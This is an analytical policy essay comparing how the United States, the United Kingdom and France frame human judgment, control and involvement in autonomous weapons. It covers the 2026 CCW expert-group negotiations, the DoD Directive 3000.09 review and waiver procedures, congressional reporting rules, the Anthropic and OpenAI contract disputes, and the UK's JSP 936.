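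The choice between "judgment" and "control" may also matter in an American contract. Varella quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the department, under which the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The 2023 directive requires human judgment and never uses the words "human control". A literal reader could conclude that the directive does not trigger the clause. A more generous reader would treat the two terms as equivalent, but the US delegation had told the expert group that they are not.

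### The September 2026 proposals and the question of care

By September the US delegation had shifted enough to accept "control" as the means by which people carry out a judgment. The chair's draft now read "control and human judgment", with "human" attached only to "judgment". In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Pakistan's delegate said the United States had proposed that morning that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon.

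That afternoon the US delegate sorted the draft's list of practical measures by what existing law requires. In the US view, some are necessary in every attack. Armed forces must use the weapon within a responsible chain of human command and control and take measures to limit harm to civilians. They must also assess the weapon's expected effects, including civilian deaths, injuries and damage. Feasibility affects how well they can do these things, for instance how long they have for an assessment, but they must always do them.

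The delegate wanted stronger wording on limiting the weapon's effects than the chair's draft, which provided that those responsible "can" limit them. The delegate replied that being able to do so is not enough, and that "human beings need to limit the effects" as the law requires. The US text would also have people direct those effects against military objectives.

Elsewhere the US text was looser than the draft. The draft barred substantial changes to a weapon's mission parameters unless a human made or authorised them, which the delegate called problematic both practically and legally. The draft also called for the ability to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner". The delegate objected that IHL sets no abstract time limits on weapons, and proposed wording adapted from the CCW's protocol on mines. Under that wording, armies would neutralise or deactivate a weapon, to the extent feasible,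 once it no longer served the military purpose for which they activated it.

In reply to the morning's US proposal, Pakistan's delegate argued that if giving effect to a judgment means only acting diligently, a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". The commander of the radar mission, for example, could study the intelligence carefully, launch, and learn half an hour later that a civilian radar has arrived in the box. If the weapon has no radio link, the commander can do nothing, despite having taken care throughout. Norway's delegate added that the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I requires a fresh assessment when circumstances change, so a judgment made before activation will not always be enough.

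The US delegate did not answer Pakistan directly that afternoon, but did address a related concern from Ireland and others that much time might pass between a human judgment and the weapon's effects. The delegate appreciated the concern but saw practical problems with addressing it, and proposed that people also act, to the extent feasible, "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene.

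This goes beyond care, because it concerns what people can do to the weapon after launch, but it does not go as far as Pakistan wanted. A commander with a working radio link would have to use it when the law requires, but the proposal does not oblige anyone to install one. For a weapon built without a link, "to the extent feasible" may therefore impose no duty.

The United States can fairly reply that the law on precautions already works this way, because it requires what is feasible. Singapore's delegate gave the example of an air-defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds, when nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. A treaty that required a human veto throughout every operation would either ban such weapons or encourage armies to pretend to comply.

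The reply works less well against a more modest demand, that a weapon stay within the limits its commander sets and stop if it cannot. Air defences can meet this demand, and Directive 3000.09 already imposed it on American weapons in 2023. If the Pentagon can require this of its own suppliers, infeasibility is a poor reason to leave it out of an international text.

The US objection seems to have had more to do with presenting such a requirement as existing law. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegate said on 3 September that the revised draft handled prohibitions and regulation well but still needed work on how it dealt with the law. The delegate said the text had to state legal principles accurately and make clear when something was not a legal principle. The delegate also reminded the group that its members belong to different treaties. The group adopted its report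 by consensus on 4 September, with the word "control" still in it.

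## How the US standard is applied: reviews, exemptions and waivers

The officials who approve each new autonomous weapon decide how much human judgment is enough. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which took effect on 25 January 2023, requires senior approval twice for most autonomous weapons. Some weapons are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for others.

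### The two approvals

1. The armed service or agency that wants the weapon works out whether it is autonomous and whether an exemption applies. A working group of officials from across the department can advise.
2. Before formal development begins, three people must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
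3. The service builds and tests the weapon.
4. Before fielding, the weapon needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, so a prototype sent to a war zone counts.
5. If the weapon's software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later differ so much that it falls outside its approval, the service must obtain both approvals again.

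The officials check different things each time.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has "the necessary capabilities to allow" it | The weapon, interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon is designed to keep to the intended time and area, or else to stop or obtain operator input | No separate item |
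| Bystanders | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for "risks to non-targets" | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for spotting new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
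| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The second check on judgment is harder to pass because the service has to demonstrate what it had previously only designed. But both approvals concern a type of weapon and a general plan for using it. For a weapon that hunts radars, officials would review the kinds of target and terrain the service had in mind, but not the specific area a commander chooses years later. Still, if they approved the weapon for use over open sea, sending it over a city could well require a new approval.

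The directive explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not eliminating them. The officials decide what level is acceptable.

### Weapons that skip the review

Among the weapons the directive covers, four groups need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
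- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions apply only to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. A crewed aircraft is presumably equipment, so an exempt weapon could still kill people.

Semi-autonomous weapons are probably the largest exempt group, so the classification in the first step matters. A service that classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous avoids the senior review, but it has to document the decision before development and again before fielding. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment and go through testing and legal review. Commanders must get the approvals that the exemption had made unnecessary before they use or modify these weapons in ways it doesn't cover.

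### The waiver

Any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on a waiver. Human Rights Watch called this a significant loophole that the 2023 revision had carried over from 2012.

The waiver covers the two approvals and their checklists, but not the separate provisions on weapon design, testing, legal review and lawful use. A weapon with a waiver must therefore still allow appropriate judgment, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that it does. These officials also decide what "appropriate" means for a new weapon, so waiving their review leaves much of the standard undefined.

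### A policy without a ban

The directive does not prohibit any class of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated on 26 March 2026, states that "U.S. policy does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

US Defense Department policy does not use the phrase "in the loop", although another common belief is that it requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision, and the revised text does not contain the phrase either. Yet in June 2026 a department official told the news site NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 an operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). An autonomous weapon needs no operator once activated, so the official's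 claim is true only if launching the weapon counts as being in the loop.

The directive is also department policy, not a statute. Ashton Carter issued it as deputy secretary in 2012, Kathleen Hicks approved the new version in the same post in 2023, and a successor can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Some of its requirements, such as compliance with the law of war, would bind the armed forces even without the directive. The senior review and the rule on human judgment come from the directive itself.

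### What the public and Congress know

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" since the directive began. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation is plausible because most guided missiles and many ship and base defences are exempt from the review, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't rule out the second.

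The department has disclosed little since then. In August 2023 a senior official said that the process had started but suggested that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In September 2023 a spokesperson declined to discuss reviews of "any particular weapon system". As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. None of these statements names a weapon that passed the review, failed it or received a waiver.

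Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), its annual defence law, to demand more information for its own defence committees:

- **Changes to the directive.** Since December 2023, *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) has required the secretary of defense to brief the committees on any change. The secretary has 30 days after making the change to do so.
- **Approvals and deployments.** *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The first was due by 31 December 2025 and had to include a comprehensive list of systems, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported.
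- **Waivers.** Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the secretary must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver should last. This law also covers "any successor directive", so the department cannot escape it by issuing a new document.

Congress thus learns of a change or waiver only afterwards, and the public may never learn of it. Classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous is not a waiver, so the waiver law requires no notice to Congress even if a service stretches the category to fit the weapon.

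### What changed in 2026

The January 2023 text was still the latest version on 26 March 2026, the date of the congressional primer. The presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the department until 3 September to update it. By early December, no reliable public report of an update had appeared. The department may have updated the text without announcing it, since the memorandum does not require publication, but it would then have had to brief the defence committees within 30 days.

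The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of military AI, though it does not itself amend the directive. It also calls for the new directive to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", but the memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment".

The memorandum requires AI for national security to be "controllable", although US diplomats had rejected "human control" in Geneva three months earlier. It defines controllability as being able to monitor how a system runs and what results it has, and to "take corrective action as needed". This is close to what other governments call direct control. Read literally, the definition might exclude an AI-guided weapon that nobody can monitor or correct after launch. However, the memorandum does not apply the definition to weapons specifically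 or require that a human do the monitoring.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that the 90-day deadline would weaken testing. In a letter of 12 June, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against US troops, and whether the department had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he also thought Congress should write the central role of humans into law.

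Congress was considering several ways of doing that. The most important was the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 NDAA, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires only that weapons be designed to allow such judgment, so a commander who never exercised any would conflict more with the draft than with the directive.

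The draft also lists features the weapons must have, including human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and a fail-safe that enables manual control. Taken literally, these would be hard to build into a weapon with no communications link. Despite this list, NOTUS noted that the draft does not explain what would count as appropriate judgment. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 8 June, would separately set design and safety requirements by statute.

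The House Armed Services Committee's version would direct the department to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The change would matter for software that draws up target lists for people to approve. Such software can shape a strike as much as a weapon's own sensors do, but the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. As of July 2026, none of these proposals had become law.

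### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command was still being planned at the start of December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo under which the department should choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but under the memo Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

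The announced plans do not change the review procedure. The 2023 directive applies to every organisation in the department, so a new command would not be exempt, and its commander would not be among the four officials who can request a waiver. The bigger change is that the command could develop and buy drones as well as use them, because Hegseth plans to give it "service-like authorities". It could then be responsible both for fielding drones quickly and for submitting the autonomous ones to a review that takes time. Special Operations Command already has both roles under the directive, but fielding autonomous weapons is not its main purpose.

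### Anthropic, OpenAI and the force of a policy

A contract dispute in 2026 tested how much the policy protects a company that does not want its AI used in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. It wanted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to accept contract changes that removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

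"Any lawful use" gives a supplier less assurance than the directive does. A weapon that did not go through the senior review and had no exemption or waiver would breach department policy, but its use could still be lawful if commanders met the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Anthropic's safeguard would have applied whatever the policy was, but it had a weakness. The directive does not define "fully autonomous" weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people cannot agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

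The government's serious argument for refusing such limits is that elected leaders and commanders, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. The June memorandum made this refusal a general rule. No company may be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the termination rule is largely considered a response to the Anthropic dispute. But if the department alone sets the limits, it can loosen them when they become inconvenient.

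OpenAI reportedly accepted a different kind of limit. Varella quotes the alleged wording, under which the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the quotation is accurate, the limit depends on rules outside the contract. No rule of IHL expressly requires human control, and the 2023 directive requires human judgment instead, so the clause may forbid very little at present.

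Even if "judgment" is read generously as a form of "control", OpenAI's clause would secure only what department policy requires at the time. If the department dropped the judgment requirement, the limit would disappear without anyone breaking the contract. A promise tied by date to the January 2023 text would still hold after the policy was revised. OpenAI's clause could also become stronger without being reworded if Congress passed a law requiring human control.

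### The Political Declaration

The United States has promoted a similar approach abroad. On 9 November 2023 the State Department published a legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls for military AI, including AI in weapons, to be used within a responsible human chain of command and control. It also asks states to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

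Here "control" refers to a military hierarchy. A state can meet that standard even if no one can limit or recall a particular weapon once it is running. The US delegation used almost the same expression at the expert group in September 2026.

By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service. They included Britain, France and Germany, each of which uses different words for the human role in its own policy. China and Russia had not endorsed it.

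## The United Kingdom: “context-appropriate human involvement”

British governments have made two promises about autonomous weapons. The first is that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The second, made later, is that people will be involved in a way that suits the context whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. The government still makes both promises, but it now uses the second to explain what the first means.

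### A pledge about machines that did not exist

Before 2022, Ministry of Defence doctrine counted a system as autonomous only if it was capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", a definition Enemark quoted to a parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*. A weapon that searches a set area for radars and attacks them does not understand its commander's intent, so it was not autonomous by this definition, and neither was any other weapon in service anywhere. The ministry could therefore renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned or planned to buy.

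Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, complained to Army Technology that the British definition gave the impression that such weapons "are unlikely to exist for a long time, if ever". Sharkey said roboticists call a robot "autonomous" if it has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program. A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence also found the British definition out of step with those of most other governments. The United States, France and Norway based their definitions on how far people were involved rather than on what the machine could understand.

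In 2017, before these criticisms appeared, the ministry repeated its pledge in new doctrine. It also reaffirmed its commitment to "human control of cutting-edge weaponry", according to The Verge Today's *UK government says humans will always be in charge*.

### What the 2022 policy rules out

The new wording appeared in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022). The main text requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". In an annex on lethal autonomous weapons, the government opposes creating or using "systems that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". It adds that using such weapons could not satisfy the fundamental principles of IHL.

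The annex is stricter than the main text because it adds "meaningful". Involvement that suited the context but was only a formality would satisfy the main text but not the annex. "Throughout their lifecycle" could mean that people must be involved at every stage, including the attack, or that their work at an early stage can make up for their absence later.

The ministry's explanation supports the second reading, at least for the moment of firing. It wrote that involvement could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its "operational parameters" beforehand. It claimed that the armed forces can have "satisfactory and rigorous human control" over such systems "without always requiring some form of real-time human supervision". It added that requiring supervision every time could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". For example, a ship under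 attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that can "open fire faster than a human could react".

Like the ship defences in the 2018 US working paper, this is an easy case, because an object approaching a warship at hypersonic speed is unlikely to be civilian. But the ministry's argument was not limited to defence, so setting parameters could also count as sufficient involvement when a commander sends a weapon to look for radars near a town.

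The same annex kept the older pledge but changed its meaning. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK Government defined "fully autonomous" weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. On this definition, a weapon that selects its own targets for two hours is not fully autonomous if people set its limits properly. A ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament made this plainer by repeating that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, then describing the human involvement that Britain will ensure "when deploying autonomous weapon systems".

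The policy also uses the terms that other governments prefer. Its ethical principles require a clear account of how people exercise "human control" over an AI system, and describe the ability to exercise "human judgement" over its outcomes as essential. The officer or official responsible for a system should not accept it unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. This rule is more demanding than the word "involvement" suggests, because someone must be able to refuse the system.

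An ethics panel advised the ministry on these principles. Its members included Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organisation that introduced the term "meaningful human control", and Merel Ekelhof, who described control in air strikes as distributed among many people. But the ministry acknowledged that the panel had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the first reaction from British campaigners, called it significant that the government recognised a line machines should not cross, but criticised the policy for lacking detail.

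### The Lords inquiry and the missing definition

A special House of Lords committee studied the subject for a year and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The committee was not hostile to the armed forces. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, describes the members as coming from "the core of the UK's political and security establishment".

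The committee was surprised that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the report, the ministry had argued that such terms had taken on meanings beyond the literal one, and that a narrow definition would soon be out of date. The committee thought a flexible definition was possible, as other states had shown. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once an operator activates it, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force by itself. A "partially" autonomous weapon would make some of those decisions itself, to varying degrees.

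The first definition is close to the American one, and it would have turned Britain's old pledge into a real restriction. The radar-hunting weapon would count as fully autonomous, so Britain could not develop one without breaking the pledge. A ship's defences might also count if they were lethal and fired without an operator.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers refused to adopt any official definition "at this time". They gave two main reasons. The first was that people who want a ban tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty, which ministers called a threat to British defence interests when Russia was at war in Ukraine. The second was that the proposed definitions describe what a system could do at one stage of its life and ignore the controls on it, so a ban might cover a weapon whose autonomous mode nobody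 ever switches on.

The second reason is somewhat persuasive, although a definition could cover the mode instead of the whole weapon. The first is less persuasive, because the United States has had a published definition since 2012 and its policy still does not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon.

The government was more accommodating about most of the other recommendations.

| What the committee wanted | What the government replied |
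|---|---|
| Human control at every stage of a weapon's life, especially when it selects and attacks targets | The government is already committed to this through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Training that gives operators the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary" | Agreed, except that operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Evidence that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning, and thresholds for a new review | A new review would be appropriate after "material changes"; the reply set no threshold |
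| A swift international agreement that prohibits weapons unable to comply with IHL | IHL already provides an effective framework, and the expert group is the best forum |
| Published minutes for the ethics panel, and a remit covering autonomous weapons | The ministry will publish the minutes, and the remit already covers the subject |

The answer on training is in tension with the 2022 policy. An operator cannot override a weapon that fires faster than a person can react, or one with no radio link. The phrase "where necessary" lets the government hold both positions, but it does not specify who decides when the ability to override is necessary.

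The reply also gives the government's fullest explanation of its phrase. "Context" covers the purpose of the mission, the physical and digital surroundings, the likely threats, the risks of the system's behaviour, and the rules that apply. A battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex city. "Human involvement" occurs at the many points where authorised and qualified people "exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit the behaviour" of a system and its effects.

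This definition is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "involvement". A technician who reads a status display is not involved in the British sense, but an engineer who decides that the software must never fire outside a set boundary is, even if the decision is made years before a war. However, "influence" is a weak verb, and the definition joins it to "direct" and "limit" with "or", so somebody who merely influenced the weapon would count.

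The government says human involvement happens in layers. Before a weapon is used, the armed forces test it, train its operators and manage the risks. During use, they follow targeting procedures, set the weapon's parameters and monitor its performance. Afterwards, they write reports, investigate incidents and update the system.

In the reply, "meaningful human control" is the aim and "context-appropriate human involvement" is the means of achieving it. In the Lords debate on 19 April 2024, the defence minister Lord Minto made involvement sound like a guarantee of control, promising involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control, responsibility and accountability", as Computer Weekly reported. But involvement in the ordinary sense does not guarantee control. Minto also rejected the committee's call for a swift treaty, calling it "a gift to our adversaries".

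In oral evidence published by the UK Parliament, Christian Enemark, who had quoted the old definition to the committee, described Britain as something of an international outlier on defining autonomous weapons, but said its concept of human involvement could "get some traction". Enemark suggested that it would help to work through what the words mean.

### JSP 936: how the ministry applies the phrase

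The ministry did some of that work in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. A JSP, or joint service publication, contains internal rules for the whole department. The November 2024 version covers all kinds of military AI, from personnel software to weapons. A project that puts AI into a weapon has to take several steps:

1. The team identifies everyone the system may affect, including the targets of military action, and assesses the ethical risks at the outset.
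2. It rates the risk by likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve the project.
3. For every agreed context of use, somebody must set out where people exercise context-appropriate involvement and who is ultimately accountable.
4. The team defines the conditions in which the AI is meant to operate and puts limits on its behaviour. These may be limits of place, time or function.
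5. If the context changes, the team must re-examine how people exercise control. If a system in service behaves unacceptably, the armed forces must withdraw it until the right authority has reviewed it.

For the radar mission, the third and fourth steps would produce something like the commander's box and timer. JSP 936 does not say how large the box may be. Moving the box from open sea to a city would change the context, so somebody would have to reassess whether the limits gave people enough control.

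Senior approval depends on the risk rating. An armed service or other major branch of the department can handle minor and moderate risks, while major risks need department-level oversight. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the department's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Under the American directive, the type of weapon triggers senior review. Britain gives special attention to "AI in kinetic effects", meaning AI that contributes to physical force, but the level of approval still depends on the risk rating.

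That rating measures the risk that remains if all the planned safeguards work as intended. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards will underestimate the risk, and may then avoid the senior officials who could have corrected the mistake.

The ministry declined to list acceptable or unacceptable systems. It wrote that a system's compliance depends on "how it does it", not on what it does. The ministry accepted that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thought it "much more likely" that developers could make any given concept comply. This position gives engineers a reason to improve a doubtful weapon instead of abandoning it. It also means outsiders cannot tell from the rules whether Britain would reject a particular weapon.

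The strictest sentence about human involvement is in a footnote, which says there must always be involvement that "achieves meaningful human control over the operation and effects of the autonomous system". Minto inferred control from involvement, but under the footnote involvement is sufficient only if it achieves control. The footnote also requires control over the weapon's operation, while in Geneva the ICRC's delegate asked only for control over effects as a matter of existing law.

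Nine months after the government refused to define autonomous weapons, JSP 936 described autonomous systems in general. Its description resembles the one in the old doctrine, except that an autonomous system no longer has to understand its commander's intent. It need only be capable of "acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators", which existing machines can do. The ministry adopted this description only for JSP 936, so the change did not formally alter the pledge about fully autonomous weapons.

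Other armed forces sometimes repeat the British wording inaccurately. An article in The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, cites JSP 936 for the standard "appropriate human oversight", although it also quotes the wording on meaningful human control. "Oversight" suggests that somebody is watching, which British policy does not always require.

JSP 936 also allows exceptions. Its cover note describes the rules as, in many ways, an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. If a project cannot meet a requirement, the team may adapt it after assessing and managing the extra risk.

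In legal reviews under Additional Protocol I, British reviewers ask whether a new weapon would be lawful and whether it can function properly for its intended purpose. In its reply to the Lords, the government described these reviews as iterative and accepted that they would have to adapt to weapons that change their behaviour by learning. Reviewers apply the law, which does not expressly require human involvement, so the ministry decides separately how much involvement a weapon needs.

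### After the 2025 defence review

The government kept the phrase after its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 but put more emphasis on speed. On 30 June 2025, the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, was asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate. He began his answer with the review's plan for "dynamic networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems", according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's progress report on responsible AI, still presented the 2022 principles and JSP 936 as the department's approach.

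In February 2026 the ministry began reviewing the safety and operating regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Its call for evidence counted a system as autonomous if it can "sense, decide, and act" with a degree of independence, according to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026). This is a much lower bar than understanding a commander's intent. The ministry evidently accepts a broad definition for safety regulation, where meeting the definition does not imply a ban.

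On 10 June, Defence Secretary John Healey and four senior military and civilian leaders sent all defence staff a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026). They called for Britain to adopt AI "faster than our adversaries" and announced a taskforce whose work would include swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. They also promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI. They called for responsible and ethical use, but did not mention human involvement, control or judgement.

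Later that month the government published its Defence Investment Plan. According to *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire*, an article on the aviation website MiGFlug, the government expects some weapons to attack without a person authorising each strike. The 2022 policy had never required approval of each target and already allowed people to exercise control by setting parameters, although the article presents such weapons as a major shift.

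Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* reported that Al Carns, then armed forces minister, had suggested there could be exceptional circumstances in which people have to be removed from targeting decisions. Existing policy already allows this for decisions about individual targets. The remark contradicts the policy, which has no exception for emergencies, only if Carns meant that nobody need set the limits either.

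Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) noted that by 1 September Healey had resigned, Dan Jarvis had succeeded him and then been replaced by Wes Streeting, and Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Politicians who did not sign the June letter are now responsible for the promised legal and ethical framework.

Critics have also questioned the last of the government's layers, the checks after an attack. Overton (2026), who writes for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticised the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. If the ministry does not know whom its weapons have harmed, it will struggle to discover that a target profile is faulty or that commanders are setting their limits too loosely.

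### Britain's argument in Geneva

At the expert group in September 2026, the British delegate supported changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", rather than asking for "human involvement". The group finally adopted that order. Portugal's delegate had argued that control must be inherently human. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, the British delegate understood the concern but replied that human mechanisms are "only one facet of the broader set of controls" that compliance with IHL may require. For the British delegate, the important thing was to keep human judgment in applying the law.

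The argument is that a commander decides whether an attack would be proportionate, as Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires, and measures of control then put that decision into effect. These measures include orders and training for people, and software that stops the weapon from leaving its area. To state this link in the text, the delegate proposed saying that measures of control "give effect to legally salient judgments". A person therefore has to decide whether an attack within a limit would be lawful, even if a machine enforces that limit.

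This position describes modern weapons more accurately than a rule that every control must be human. A boundary enforced by software protects civilians even if nobody is watching. But the position departs from Britain's domestic wording in JSP 936, which requires "meaningful human control" and so applies "human" to the control itself. The government can reconcile the two by saying that software controls are human when people choose and set them. On that reading, though, Britain would have given up very little by accepting Portugal's demand.

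A harder problem arises when the controls fail to carry out the judgment. The British delegate described how judgment and controls should fit together, but did not say that a commander must not use a weapon whose controls are inadequate. Britain's own rules come closer to that requirement, because under them responsible officials are not to accept a system they cannot adequately control.

Two days later the chair circulated a revised report. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate called it clearer and more concise, and respected its "careful balance". The delegate also expected lawyers and technical experts to keep discussing what its principles mean, so Britain did not treat the agreed wording as settling their meaning.

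### "Human involvement" in the REAIM declarations

Britain's term "involvement" has had more success in political declarations, which impose no legal duties on states. The government told the Lords that Britain and 51 other states had issued a joint statement in May 2023 calling for "an appropriate level of human involvement" throughout a weapon's life. The term also appeared at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea launched in The Hague in February 2023.

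At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". It calls for "appropriate human involvement" in developing, deploying and using military AI, including measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force. "Involvement" is the broad term there, covering both of the disputed terms, "judgment" and "control". Britain and the United States endorsed the text, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration. Britain signed it, while the United States and China declined.

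## France, Germany and the two-tier approach

France divides autonomous weapons into two classes and has renounced only one. Germany rejects much the same class. In Geneva, the two governments have developed this division into the "two-tier approach", under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Both governments prefer the word "control", but very little human control may be enough to keep a weapon out of the prohibited class.

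### The French line

Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, promised in a speech on 5 April 2019 that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), Françoise Dumas, who chaired the defence committee of France's lower house, attributed the pledge to public fears about "killer robots". The pledge gave engineers little guidance, and in January 2020 Parly asked the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee for an opinion. The committee responded with its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), dated 29 April 2021. The French terms come from the original, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021).

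| | Fully autonomous | Partially autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| French term | SALA, *système d'armes létal autonome* | SALIA, *système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie* |
| Literal translation | Lethal autonomous weapon system | Lethal weapon system integrating autonomy |
| Official English | LAWS | PALWS, "partially autonomous lethal weapon system" |
| Rules of operation | The weapon can change its own rules beyond the framework set for it | The weapon cannot leave its framework |
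| Assessing the situation | The weapon can act without any assessment by commanders | Commanders assess the situation, then assign tasks within limits of time and space |
| Safeguards | The definition requires none | Built-in features prevent failures, misuse and neglect by commanders |
| French policy | Renounced | Allowed under human command |

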